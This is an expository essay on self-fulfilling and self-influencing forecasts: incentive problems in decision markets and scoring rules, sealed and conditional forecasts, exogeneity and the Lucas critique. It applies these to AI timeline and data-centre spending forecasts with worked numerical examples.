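In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which turn conditional forecasts into prices. A company choosing between two projects opens a prediction market on each. It picks the project with the better price and cancels all bets on the other.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of why this gives traders a reason to lie. A company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market puts the chance of a profit at two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. The market pays each trader for how much she improves the forecast, according to a version of the squared-error rule.

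If the trader is honest about both wind and solar, the company invests in wind. She earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast and the company cancels the bets on solar. If she instead claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar and she earns 2/9 of a point on average for correcting the solar forecast. Nobody can prove that she lied about wind, because the company never invests in it. The lie lowers the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%.

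Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm discovered this problem in 2010 and showed that a single forecaster also has a reason to lie if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. She may, for example, steer the decision towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who falsely predicts a severe traffic jam on an unpredictable road. Drivers take another road, where her forecast is accurate, so the false one is never tested. The researchers prove that ordinary scoring rules can reward such distortion even when the forecast for each action does not change that action's outcome.

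Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen and to divide each score by that chance. Suppose the company invests in the project with the better price 90% of the time and in the other 10% of the time. When it picks the less likely project, it multiplies the payments on that project by ten. On average, the trader then earns as much from each market as if the company always tried both projects. She still gains 0.22 points for correcting solar, but she now loses 0.32 for lying about wind, a net loss of 0.10.

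The decision-maker is like a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if she might mark any of them and gives more weight to those she is less likely to mark.

The drawback is that the company must sometimes make the worse choice. In the example, this lowers its chance of a profit only from 40% to 39.3%. But a government that used such a market to decide whether to allow a dangerous AI model would occasionally have to allow one that traders expected to cause a disaster. It could reduce the chance of this to one in 10,000, but it would then have to multiply the payments by 10,000 in those rare cases, and few traders could afford the losses.

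*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that traders don't need to know the exact odds as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. A government would find it hard to earn that trust, because everyone would expect it to ignore the lottery if the result was a disastrous action.

A lottery whose odds depend only on public prices also keeps the managers' private knowledge from influencing the decision, so the prices show the effect of each action.

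The decision-maker can avoid the lottery by asking one expert for a recommendation and paying her according to the result. If the expert gets $1 when the project makes a profit, she expects 40 cents from recommending wind and 33 cents from recommending solar, so she recommends wind. This payment alone doesn't give her a reason to publish accurate probabilities. Boeken and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small to change the recommendation, here less than about 7 cents. To set the bonus, the decision-maker has to know roughly how much better the best action is than the second best. For AI policy, everyone would also have to agree on how to measure a good result.

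Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, still describe using markets to make real decisions as a hard problem.

### Why paying for accuracy rewards distortion

As the earlier coin example showed, a forecaster paid for accuracy can gain by exaggerating even when there is no decision to steer. Suppose an event would have a 60% chance if the forecast had no influence, and that the forecast *f* pulls the true probability *q* a fifth of the way towards itself:

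*q* = 0.2*f* + 0.8 × 0.6

A forecast of 0.6 is self-consistent, because the event then has a probability of exactly 0.6. But a forecaster who wants the lowest expected squared error will publish a different number. That error has two parts:

expected error = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the square of the gap between the forecast and the true probability. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it shrinks as *q* moves away from one half. Substituting for *q*, the first part becomes 0.64(*f* − 0.6)², which has a slope of 1.28(*f* − 0.6). The second part has a slope of 0.2(1 − 2*q*), or 0.008 − 0.08*f*. The error is lowest where the two slopes add up to zero:

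1.2*f* − 0.76 = 0, so *f* ≈ 0.633

Near 0.6, a small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the first part but still lowers the second. The forecaster therefore publishes 63.3%, and the event has a probability of 60.7%.

The expected error falls only from 0.2400 to 0.2393, so a forecaster who values her reputation might not bother. The distortion grows quickly with the feedback coefficient, *b*, though, as the table shows for the same event:

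| *b* | Self-consistent forecast | Forecast with the lowest expected error | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 61.3% | 60.1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | 80% |

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derives a general formula for this case. He also studies forecasts that make events less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because she seems sure to win. The forecaster then scores best by publishing a number closer to 50% than the true probability is.

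Chan shows that fines for misreporting don't fully solve the problem. In his model, an audit is more likely to catch a larger lie. No matter how high the fine is, the forecaster still gains from a small enough lie, because halving the lie halves her gain but cuts the expected fine to about a quarter.

### Paying for an honest forecast

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and fining her if an audit finds that she misreported. With nothing to gain from the outcome, she does best to tell the truth. But the auditor needs a way to find out what she really believed, such as access to her internal documents. A fixed fee also gives her no reason to do careful research.

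Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, ask whether a different scoring rule could keep forecasts honest when they influence the outcome. They consider rules under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. For every such rule, they find cases in which the forecaster scores better by reporting something other than the only self-consistent forecast. This almost always happens if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class. In their simulations with the squared-error rule, forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10%.

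For a yes-or-no question, a rule can bring the best forecast as close to a self-consistent one as we like, provided there is a limit to how strongly the forecast affects the event. To see how, let *G*(*f*) be an honest forecaster's average score when an event has probability *f* and forecasts have no influence. At the forecast with the best expected score,

*f* − *q* = *b* × *G*′(*f*) / *G*″(*f*)

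where *G*′ is the slope of *G* and *G*″ its curvature. With the squared-error rule this gives 0.2 × 0.267 / 2, or about 2.7 percentage points, as in the example. A rule that curves more strongly for its slope leaves a smaller gap. If *G* is an exponential, e²⁰ᶠ, the ratio is always 1/20 and the gap is one percentage point.

Such a rule would give the forecaster almost no reason to be careful about unlikely events, because a small mistake would lower her score about 22,000 times as much when the true probability was 60% as when it was 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that their bound on the gap can't be made arbitrarily small when a question has more than two possible answers, such as the year in which AI will reach some capability.

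They find better results when forecasters don't consider their own influence. A small trader in a prediction market can't move the price, so she takes the probability as given. In the example, the event has a 60.7% chance when the price is 63.3 cents, so traders sell until the price reaches 60 cents. A trader rich enough to move the price would again have a reason to distort it. Repeated retraining, described earlier, leads to self-consistent forecasts in a similar way, because each new model is trained as if the existing data were fixed.

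Boeken and colleagues propose paying the forecaster only for the first part of the squared error, the gap between *f* and *q*. Making an event more predictable then earns her nothing. But *q* is unknown, so the payer has to estimate it from at least two outcomes under the same action, which rules out one-off events such as the first arrival of human-level AI. They also cite a 2025 proposal by Rubi Hudson, in which forecasters compete and one's gain is another's loss. This should remove much of a forecaster's reason to make the event more predictable, since doing so would also help her rivals.

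Even an honest forecaster may have no reason to prefer the better of two self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run are both self-consistent and have the same expected squared error, 0.09.

### Keeping the forecast secret

The simplest way to stop a forecast from affecting its outcome is to hide it until the outcome is known. A forecaster can seal her number in an envelope, or publish a digital fingerprint that later proves she didn't change it. Readers can't react to a number they haven't seen, so *b* is zero.

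Sealed forecasts are good for finding out who forecasts well. But if a company learns only after an accident that the forecast gave it a 40% chance, it is too late to prevent it by installing the safeguards. Showing the forecast only to the company beforehand would let it act on the warning, but the forecast could then again affect the outcome through the company's decision.

A compromise is to seal a few forecasts at random and pay the forecaster only for those. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke have proposed a version of this for AI systems that answer questions. The forecaster doesn't know which forecasts will be sealed, so she always predicts what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In the example with *b* = 0.2, suppose people who see no forecast act as if the probability were 50%. She then reports the event's probability as 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.48, or 58%. When people do read the forecast,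 the probability rises to 59.6%, so the published forecast is 1.6 percentage points too low. A government deciding whether to act may still find it useful to know what would happen without the forecast.

Forecasters can also limit their forecasts to a period too short for anyone to react. Boeken and colleagues cite a group of Covid researchers who published forecasts only for brief periods, in which they expected new public health measures to make little difference. Similarly, a three-month forecast of AI progress can't lead to a new data centre within those three months. But a developer can pause training within days or practise for a benchmark within weeks, so short forecasts are better at preventing feedback through construction than feedback through developers' decisions. They also give governments little time to prepare.

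### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would describe what happens if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had been assuming there wouldn't be any. The group considered the new approach more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. On that assumption of maximum speed, one of its forecasters gives a 60% chance that, by January 2030, a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

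The condition removes the feedback that comes from deliberate slowdowns. If Congress, alarmed by the 60% figure, banned large training runs, or a laboratory read the forecast and chose to pause, that wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong.

It still allows feedback through money, because it doesn't specify how much companies will spend, and one of the group's methods relies on their future revenue. Forecasts can also draw researchers into the field or lead suppliers to plan for the same date.

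Removing only one kind of feedback can increase the total, as in the first section's example, where *b* rose from zero to 0.4 once regulation no longer offset money and effort. The AI Futures condition makes the forecast clearer but may also make it more self-fulfilling.

The selection problem could also lead readers to misunderstand the condition. Suppose AI is equally likely to need two years or six to reach some capability, and that governments would halt development in four out of five of the fast cases and none of the slow ones. In the cases without a halt, AI takes 5.3 years on average, because most of them are slow. If governments couldn't halt development, the average would be four years. The AI Futures Project's computer model leaves out deliberate slowdowns, so its dates correspond to the four-year figure. Someone who checked those dates only against cases in which governments chose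 not to halt development would find them too early.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic mean that progress in 2026 was already slower than technically feasible. On a strict reading, the condition has therefore failed and nobody can ever score the forecasts. In practice, judges could allow for short recorded pauses, as the previous section suggested. But after a two-year ban on large training runs, they would mostly be guessing what the date would have been without the ban.

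The group could remove more of the feedback by publishing a table of dates for several levels of spending. Assuming, as before, that computing power grows fivefold a year, a capability 36 months away at planned spending would be about 34.3 months away if companies spent 25% more. Investors who read both dates might decide to spend more, but that would change which date applied and leave both forecasts correct. The project's latest model can already simulate policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, so it may be able to produce such a table. The table still wouldn't account for researchers who joined the field because of the forecast, and whose work could bring both dates forward.

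## When can AI forecasts be treated as exogenous inputs?

Many people who need AI forecasts don't make their own. A grid operator may take someone else's forecast of spending on data centres and work out how much electricity they will need. If she treats the forecast as exogenous, she holds it fixed while she works out everything else. Whether that is safe depends on her question. In 1983 the economists Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined three grades of exogeneity, which suit three different uses:

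| Grade | Use | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Estimating a relation from past data | The way the input came about holds no further information about the relation |
| Strong | Projecting the relation forward | Weak exogeneity holds, and past outcomes don't help to predict the input |
| Super | Predicting the effect of a policy | Weak exogeneity holds, and the relation stays the same when a policy changes the input |

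Let *x* be companies' yearly spending on data centres, in billions of dollars, and *w* the growth in electricity demand, in gigawatts:

*w* = *kx* + *u*

Here *k* is the demand that each extra billion adds, and *u* is every other change in demand. Engle, Hendry and Richard split the joint probability of demand and spending into two factors:

P(*w*, *x*) = P(*w* | *x*; *k*) × P(*x*; *m*)

The first factor describes how demand depends on spending. The second describes how companies choose their spending, and *m* stands for whatever governs that choice. If spending is weakly exogenous, the operator can learn nothing about *k* from *m*, so she can estimate *k* from the first factor alone. She can't do this if companies spend most in years when factories close and free up power. The closures slow the growth of total demand in the years of highest spending, so her estimate of *k* will be too low.

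Suppose she correctly estimates *k* as 0.025, and companies plan to spend $800 billion in each of the next two years. She projects 20 gigawatts of new demand a year, or 40 in all. But each new gigawatt lengthens the queue for grid connections, and companies respond by cutting the next year's spending by $10 billion. They therefore spend only $600 billion in the second year, and demand grows by 35 gigawatts in total. Spending is weakly exogenous but not strongly exogenous, because past demand affects it.

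Now suppose the government caps spending at $600 billion a year. The operator predicts that yearly demand growth will fall from 20 gigawatts to 15. But companies with less to spend buy cheaper chips that waste more power, which raises *k* to 0.03, so demand still grows by 18 gigawatts. The cap cuts growth by 2 gigawatts instead of 5 because spending wasn't super exogenous. Weak exogeneity alone doesn't rule this out, as *Limit Theory under Network Dependence and Nonstationarity* (2023) points out. *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) discusses whether values like *k* stay stable when policy changes, among the conditions for reliable policy analysis.

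An input can meet these conditions and still affect the outcome. The misprinted survey in the first section changed what investors did, but it was weakly exogenous for the feedback coefficient, *b*, because the misprint had nothing to do with the true state of AI. Honest forecasts usually aren't weakly exogenous for *b*, because they share causes with the outcome. They can still be weakly exogenous for a different quantity, such as the slope for predicting the outcome from the forecast. In the earlier regression example, the correct slope for prediction was 1.0, five times the forecast's true effect.

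AI forecasts are unlikely to be strongly exogenous over several years. Forecasters revise their dates when they see new models, so past progress helps predict future forecasts. An analyst projecting AI spending to 2032 can't assume that investors will still be reading 2026 forecasts.

### The Lucas critique

The spending cap illustrates a problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. Economists were estimating how people had responded to past policies and using the estimates to predict the effects of new ones. Lucas objected that people's responses depend on the policy, so an estimate from the old policy may be wrong under the new one. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) reproduces his notation, in which the parameters that describe behaviour (*θ*) vary with those that govern policy (*λ*).

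The same objection applies to *b*. Suppose a government agency has published honest forecasts of AI spending for years, and each extra $100 billion in the forecast has added $20 billion to spending, so *b* is estimated at 0.2. An official who wants more data centres decides to add $100 billion to every forecast. She may get her extra $20 billion in the first year, but investors will soon notice that the forecasts are now too high and start subtracting $100 billion from them. The estimate was correct for honest forecasts, but she can't use it to predict the effect of exaggerating every forecast.

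Lucas stressed people's expectations, but *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) argues that the problem can affect any statistical model, and that people may change their behaviour for reasons other than their expectations. For example, the companies that switched to cheaper chips did so because they had less to spend.

A small change in policy may escape the critique. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha, and by Sims and Zha, that people take a long time to notice a modest change. If the agency's forecasts typically miss by $100 billion, investors might take years to notice an extra $10 billion. According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), what matters is whether people see the change as a departure from the usual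 policy or as a new policy. A large exaggeration that the agency repeats every year will eventually look like a new policy.

Economists can test for super exogeneity by finding dates when the input's behavior changed suddenly and checking whether its relation with the outcome changed too. *What Does it Take to Control Global Temperatures* (2023) uses such a test before simulating climate policies. Volcanic activity had disturbed the model's inputs but didn't help explain the outcome once the inputs were accounted for, which suggests that the relation was stable.

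A relation that passes the test may still be unstable. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) describes a disagreement about tests on models of monetary policy. Lindé argued in 2001 that the test can't detect the Lucas critique in small samples. Rudebusch concluded in 2005 that the critique mattered only modestly for these models, and that a weak test probably didn't explain the failure to find changes. For AI, Lindé's argument seems the stronger one, because the boom in data-centre spending has produced only a few years of data and one obvious break, in 2024.

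### The cost of holding a forecast fixed

In the earlier example of AI companies' capital expenditure, spending was *y* = 500 + 0.2*f*, in billions of dollars, and a forecast of 625 came true. Suppose a new tax reduces *a*, the part of spending that doesn't depend on the forecast, from 500 to 450. An analyst who holds the forecast at 625 predicts spending of

450 + 0.2 × 625 = 575

which is a fall of 50. But forecasters hear about the tax as well. If they publish 575, investors spend less and the total falls to 565. If they then publish 565, it falls to 563. The forecast that comes true is

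450 / (1 − 0.2) = 562.5

so the full fall is 62.5. The analyst has missed 12.5 of it, or a fifth. In this model, holding the forecast fixed always misses a share *b* of the full effect. If *b* is negative, the analyst overstates the effect instead.

Her answer of 50 would be right if nobody revised the forecast in time to affect spending. If the tax takes effect in November and companies have already signed their contracts for the year, she can hold the forecast fixed for that year but not for the next.

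### Growth inferred from projected spending

Wachter and Wachter use the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to estimate how much AI will add to economic growth. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, about the same in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter use $755 billion for 2026, mostly from the companies' own forecasts, and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion total for 2024 to 2027 was still a forecast.

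They then ask how much more productive AI must have become to make this spending worthwhile. They assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year. If spending in 2022 only replaced what had worn out, the companies owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of AI capital. In their model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity jumps by a factor *g*, companies must spend enough over four years to enlarge their capital by that factor and to replace what wears out:

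2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + *g* − 1 + 0.75*g*)

This gives a *g* of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter treat the jump as something that happened before 2024 and caused the spending.

They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They justify this uncertainty partly with the wide range of Metaculus forecasts. This gives three scenarios, with zero, one or two extra jumps.

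If companies are spending partly because of optimistic AI forecasts, the spending overstates the jump. Suppose that without this feedback, spending in 2026 and 2027 would be a quarter lower. The same equation then gives a *g* of about 2.3. The last column shows what happens to growth if the rest of the model stays the same:

| Extra jumps | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | With 2026–27 spending a quarter lower |
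|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 4% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 33% |

Total spending over the four years is only 19% lower, but the largest growth figure falls by more than 40%, because the model applies the same jump three times.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method reveals what managers believe, and that managers may be caught up in a bubble. Companies may also overspend because each hopes to win the whole market, so Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This recalculation removes one explanation for overspending, but all five companies could still be trusting the same forecasts. The estimate could also be too low, for example if cautious managers invest less than they should.

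Treating the spending figures as fixed is reasonable for working out what managers would have to believe to justify them, but much riskier for forecasting economic growth. The model could also understate the damage from a policy that cuts AI spending. If a government halved the amount of AI capital, AI output in the model would fall by only about 21%, because the jump in productivity has already happened and capital accounts for a third of output. In reality, developers also use data centres to build better AI systems, so a cut in spending could prevent later jumps in productivity.

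### Dates inferred from revenue

The AI Futures Project uses revenue to predict when AI companies will have an "automated coder", a system that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Its forecasters found that the leading developer's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI. They guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would earn, then extend this relation to find the matching index score. The predicted date depends on how fast the index rises to that score.

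Suppose the leading developer earns $50 billion a year, and the forecasters guess that an automated coder would go with $1 trillion. At their current estimate of revenue growth, which is between fivefold and sevenfold a year, the wait is 18 to 22 months. At sixfold growth it is

ln(1,000 / 50) / ln(6) = 1.67 years, or about 20 months

The method assumes that revenue reflects what AI can do. But some customers may buy AI because they have read that it will soon transform their industry, even if it isn't yet much use to them. If these customers have always provided a fifth of revenue, only $40 billion of the $50 billion reflects capability, and the wait for the automated coder is about a month and a half longer. The error is larger if their share rises suddenly. If they provided nothing last year and a fifth of revenue this year, revenue has grown sixfold but the part that reflects capability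 has grown only 4.8-fold. The wait is then about 25 months, and an analyst who ignored the feedback would expect the automated coder almost five months too early.

Feedback through investment would have the opposite effect. The AI Futures Project's model lets AI speed up AI research, but it takes the growth of computing power from a separate projection. When the project published its new method, one of its forecasters said the projection was more than half a year old and that he now expected more spending. If the project's dates lead investors to fund more data centres than the projection includes, the automated coder will arrive sooner than the model predicts. Nobody can tell which way the forecast is biased without measuring both effects.

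Some of the forecasters' other assumptions make the method less sensitive to enthusiasm. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they used a lower growth rate because they expected a slowdown. They also give revenue less weight than they give their preferred method, which tracks how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Investment solved inside the model

An analyst can avoid choosing a spending forecast by using a model that calculates how much people will invest. In Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), investment pays for computing power and research, which allow AI to do more tasks. This automation raises output, and some of the extra output is invested in AI. A hypothetical planner chooses saving and investment each year to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

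In the standard version, the planner foresees the future perfectly, so the model finds a self-consistent path, where expectations match what happens, like the forecast of 625 in the spending example. If a user makes investment more expensive, the planner recalculates every later year, so the model includes the knock-on effects that a fixed forecast leaves out. The model is also based on people's preferences and the available technology, which should change less with policy than past spending habits do. Economists turned to such models partly in response to Lucas.

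The user still has to supply other inputs, including how much computing power AI needs to automate all work. If she takes this from the same researchers whose AI timelines she wants to check, the model's output will reflect their view of AI. Unlike real investors, the planner can't join a bubble or race a rival, and Epoch left the structure of the AI market for later work. *GATE* will predict too little investment if real companies overspend because they fear falling behind, and too much if they hold back because they can't be sure that AI will be profitable.

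An optional addition to the model makes investors uncertain about how much computing power automation needs. They start with beliefs about this and revise them as they see results, which Epoch expects to lead to more moderate investment than perfect foresight would. A user could represent an optimistic forecast by changing the initial beliefs, then measure how much sooner automation arrives in the model. But the user would first have to decide how much a published forecast changes investors' beliefs, which the model doesn't estimate.

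### Timelines and spending as confirmation of each other

Expert forecasts and company spending, which people often cite together as evidence that AI is advancing quickly, are probably not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Sarma and colleagues see a circularity between large budgets and short timelines, as described in the first section. They also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead both groups to make the same mistakes.

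Yet Sarma and colleagues don't always follow their own warning. In their summary, they describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and say that agreement among them strengthens the case for earlier dates. They also give both capital investment and the shift to earlier timelines their highest rating for robustness, which they say measures consistency and independence. As further support, they cite a European assessment that they call independent, although it reviewed the same evidence and was also published by RAND.

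A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If *n* sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent sources:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.47

or about one and a half independent sources. Suppose each typically misses the true date by 10 years. Averaging five independent sources would reduce the typical error to 4.5 years, but with a correlation of 0.6 it falls only to 8.2 years. More sources of the same kind hardly help, since even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7 independent ones. The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the true figure for forecasts of human-level AI, because none of them has yet turned out right or wrong.

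Wachter and Wachter's study shows how one belief can enter a calculation several times. Their estimate of Amazon's spending in 2027 relies partly on large orders from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose plans presumably depend on their own timelines. They use Metaculus forecasts to help justify the chance of further jumps, and they derive the long-run chance of a jump from share prices. If investors, forecasters and AI companies are all too optimistic for the same reason, all three inputs will be too high.

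Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was struck that three methods, based on revenue, programming speed and the length of tasks AI can complete, gave him almost the same date for the arrival of an automated coder. He took this as some reason for confidence, and it is, since the methods could have disagreed. But they all use the same model of how AI improves, and he chose the uncertain inputs to each. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured such inputs when they fit their existing views, though they tried to choose them without first looking at the results.

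The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) interprets the spending more cautiously, describing the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centres as a bet that computing power will remain important. It says that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. On this reading, the spending is good evidence of what developers believe and of how much computing power they will have, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

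### Checks before using a forecast

Whether an analyst can treat a forecast as exogenous depends on who reads it and whether they can change the outcome. A school that changes its lessons in response to an AI timeline won't affect AI progress, so it can take the timeline as given if the forecaster has accounted for what more influential readers will do. A government that might ban large training runs can't take the timeline as given, because its own decision could make the date wrong. It needs conditional forecasts like those in the previous section.

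She can then work out the most that readers could change the outcome, even without an estimate of *b*. Suppose the companies that take a forecast seriously control a tenth of AI spending, and none would change its AI budget by more than 20%. Their direct response can't change total spending by more than 2%, although rivals and suppliers may add to it. If a 2% change wouldn't affect her conclusion, she can ignore the direct response. The speed of the response matters too, since companies can pause training much faster than they can build data centres.

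An analyst also needs to check what data a forecast is based on. Suppose she raises her estimate of electricity demand by 10% because companies plan to spend more on data centres, and by another 10% because a new AI timeline is shorter. If the forecaster shortened the timeline because of the same spending plans, the analyst has counted them twice. If she wants to estimate what the forecast itself caused, this shared evidence also biases her estimate, as the earlier regression example showed.

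Finally, she can repeat the analysis with several values of *b*. Suppose a company that makes electrical transformers is deciding whether to build a factory. AI spending is $625 billion a year, and a proposed tax would reduce it by $50 billion if forecasts didn't change. The table shows the full effect once they do:

| *b* | Full fall in spending | Spending after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | $38 billion | $587 billion |
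| 0 | $50 billion | $575 billion |
| 0.2 | $62.5 billion | $562.5 billion |
| 0.4 | $83 billion | $542 billion |

If the factory makes a profit whenever AI spending is above $500 billion, the company should build it at every value in the table, and the analyst can hold the forecast fixed. If the factory needs $550 billion in AI spending to make a profit, the decision changes when *b* reaches one-third. She then has to judge whether *b* is above or below one-third, which is easier than estimating *b* exactly.
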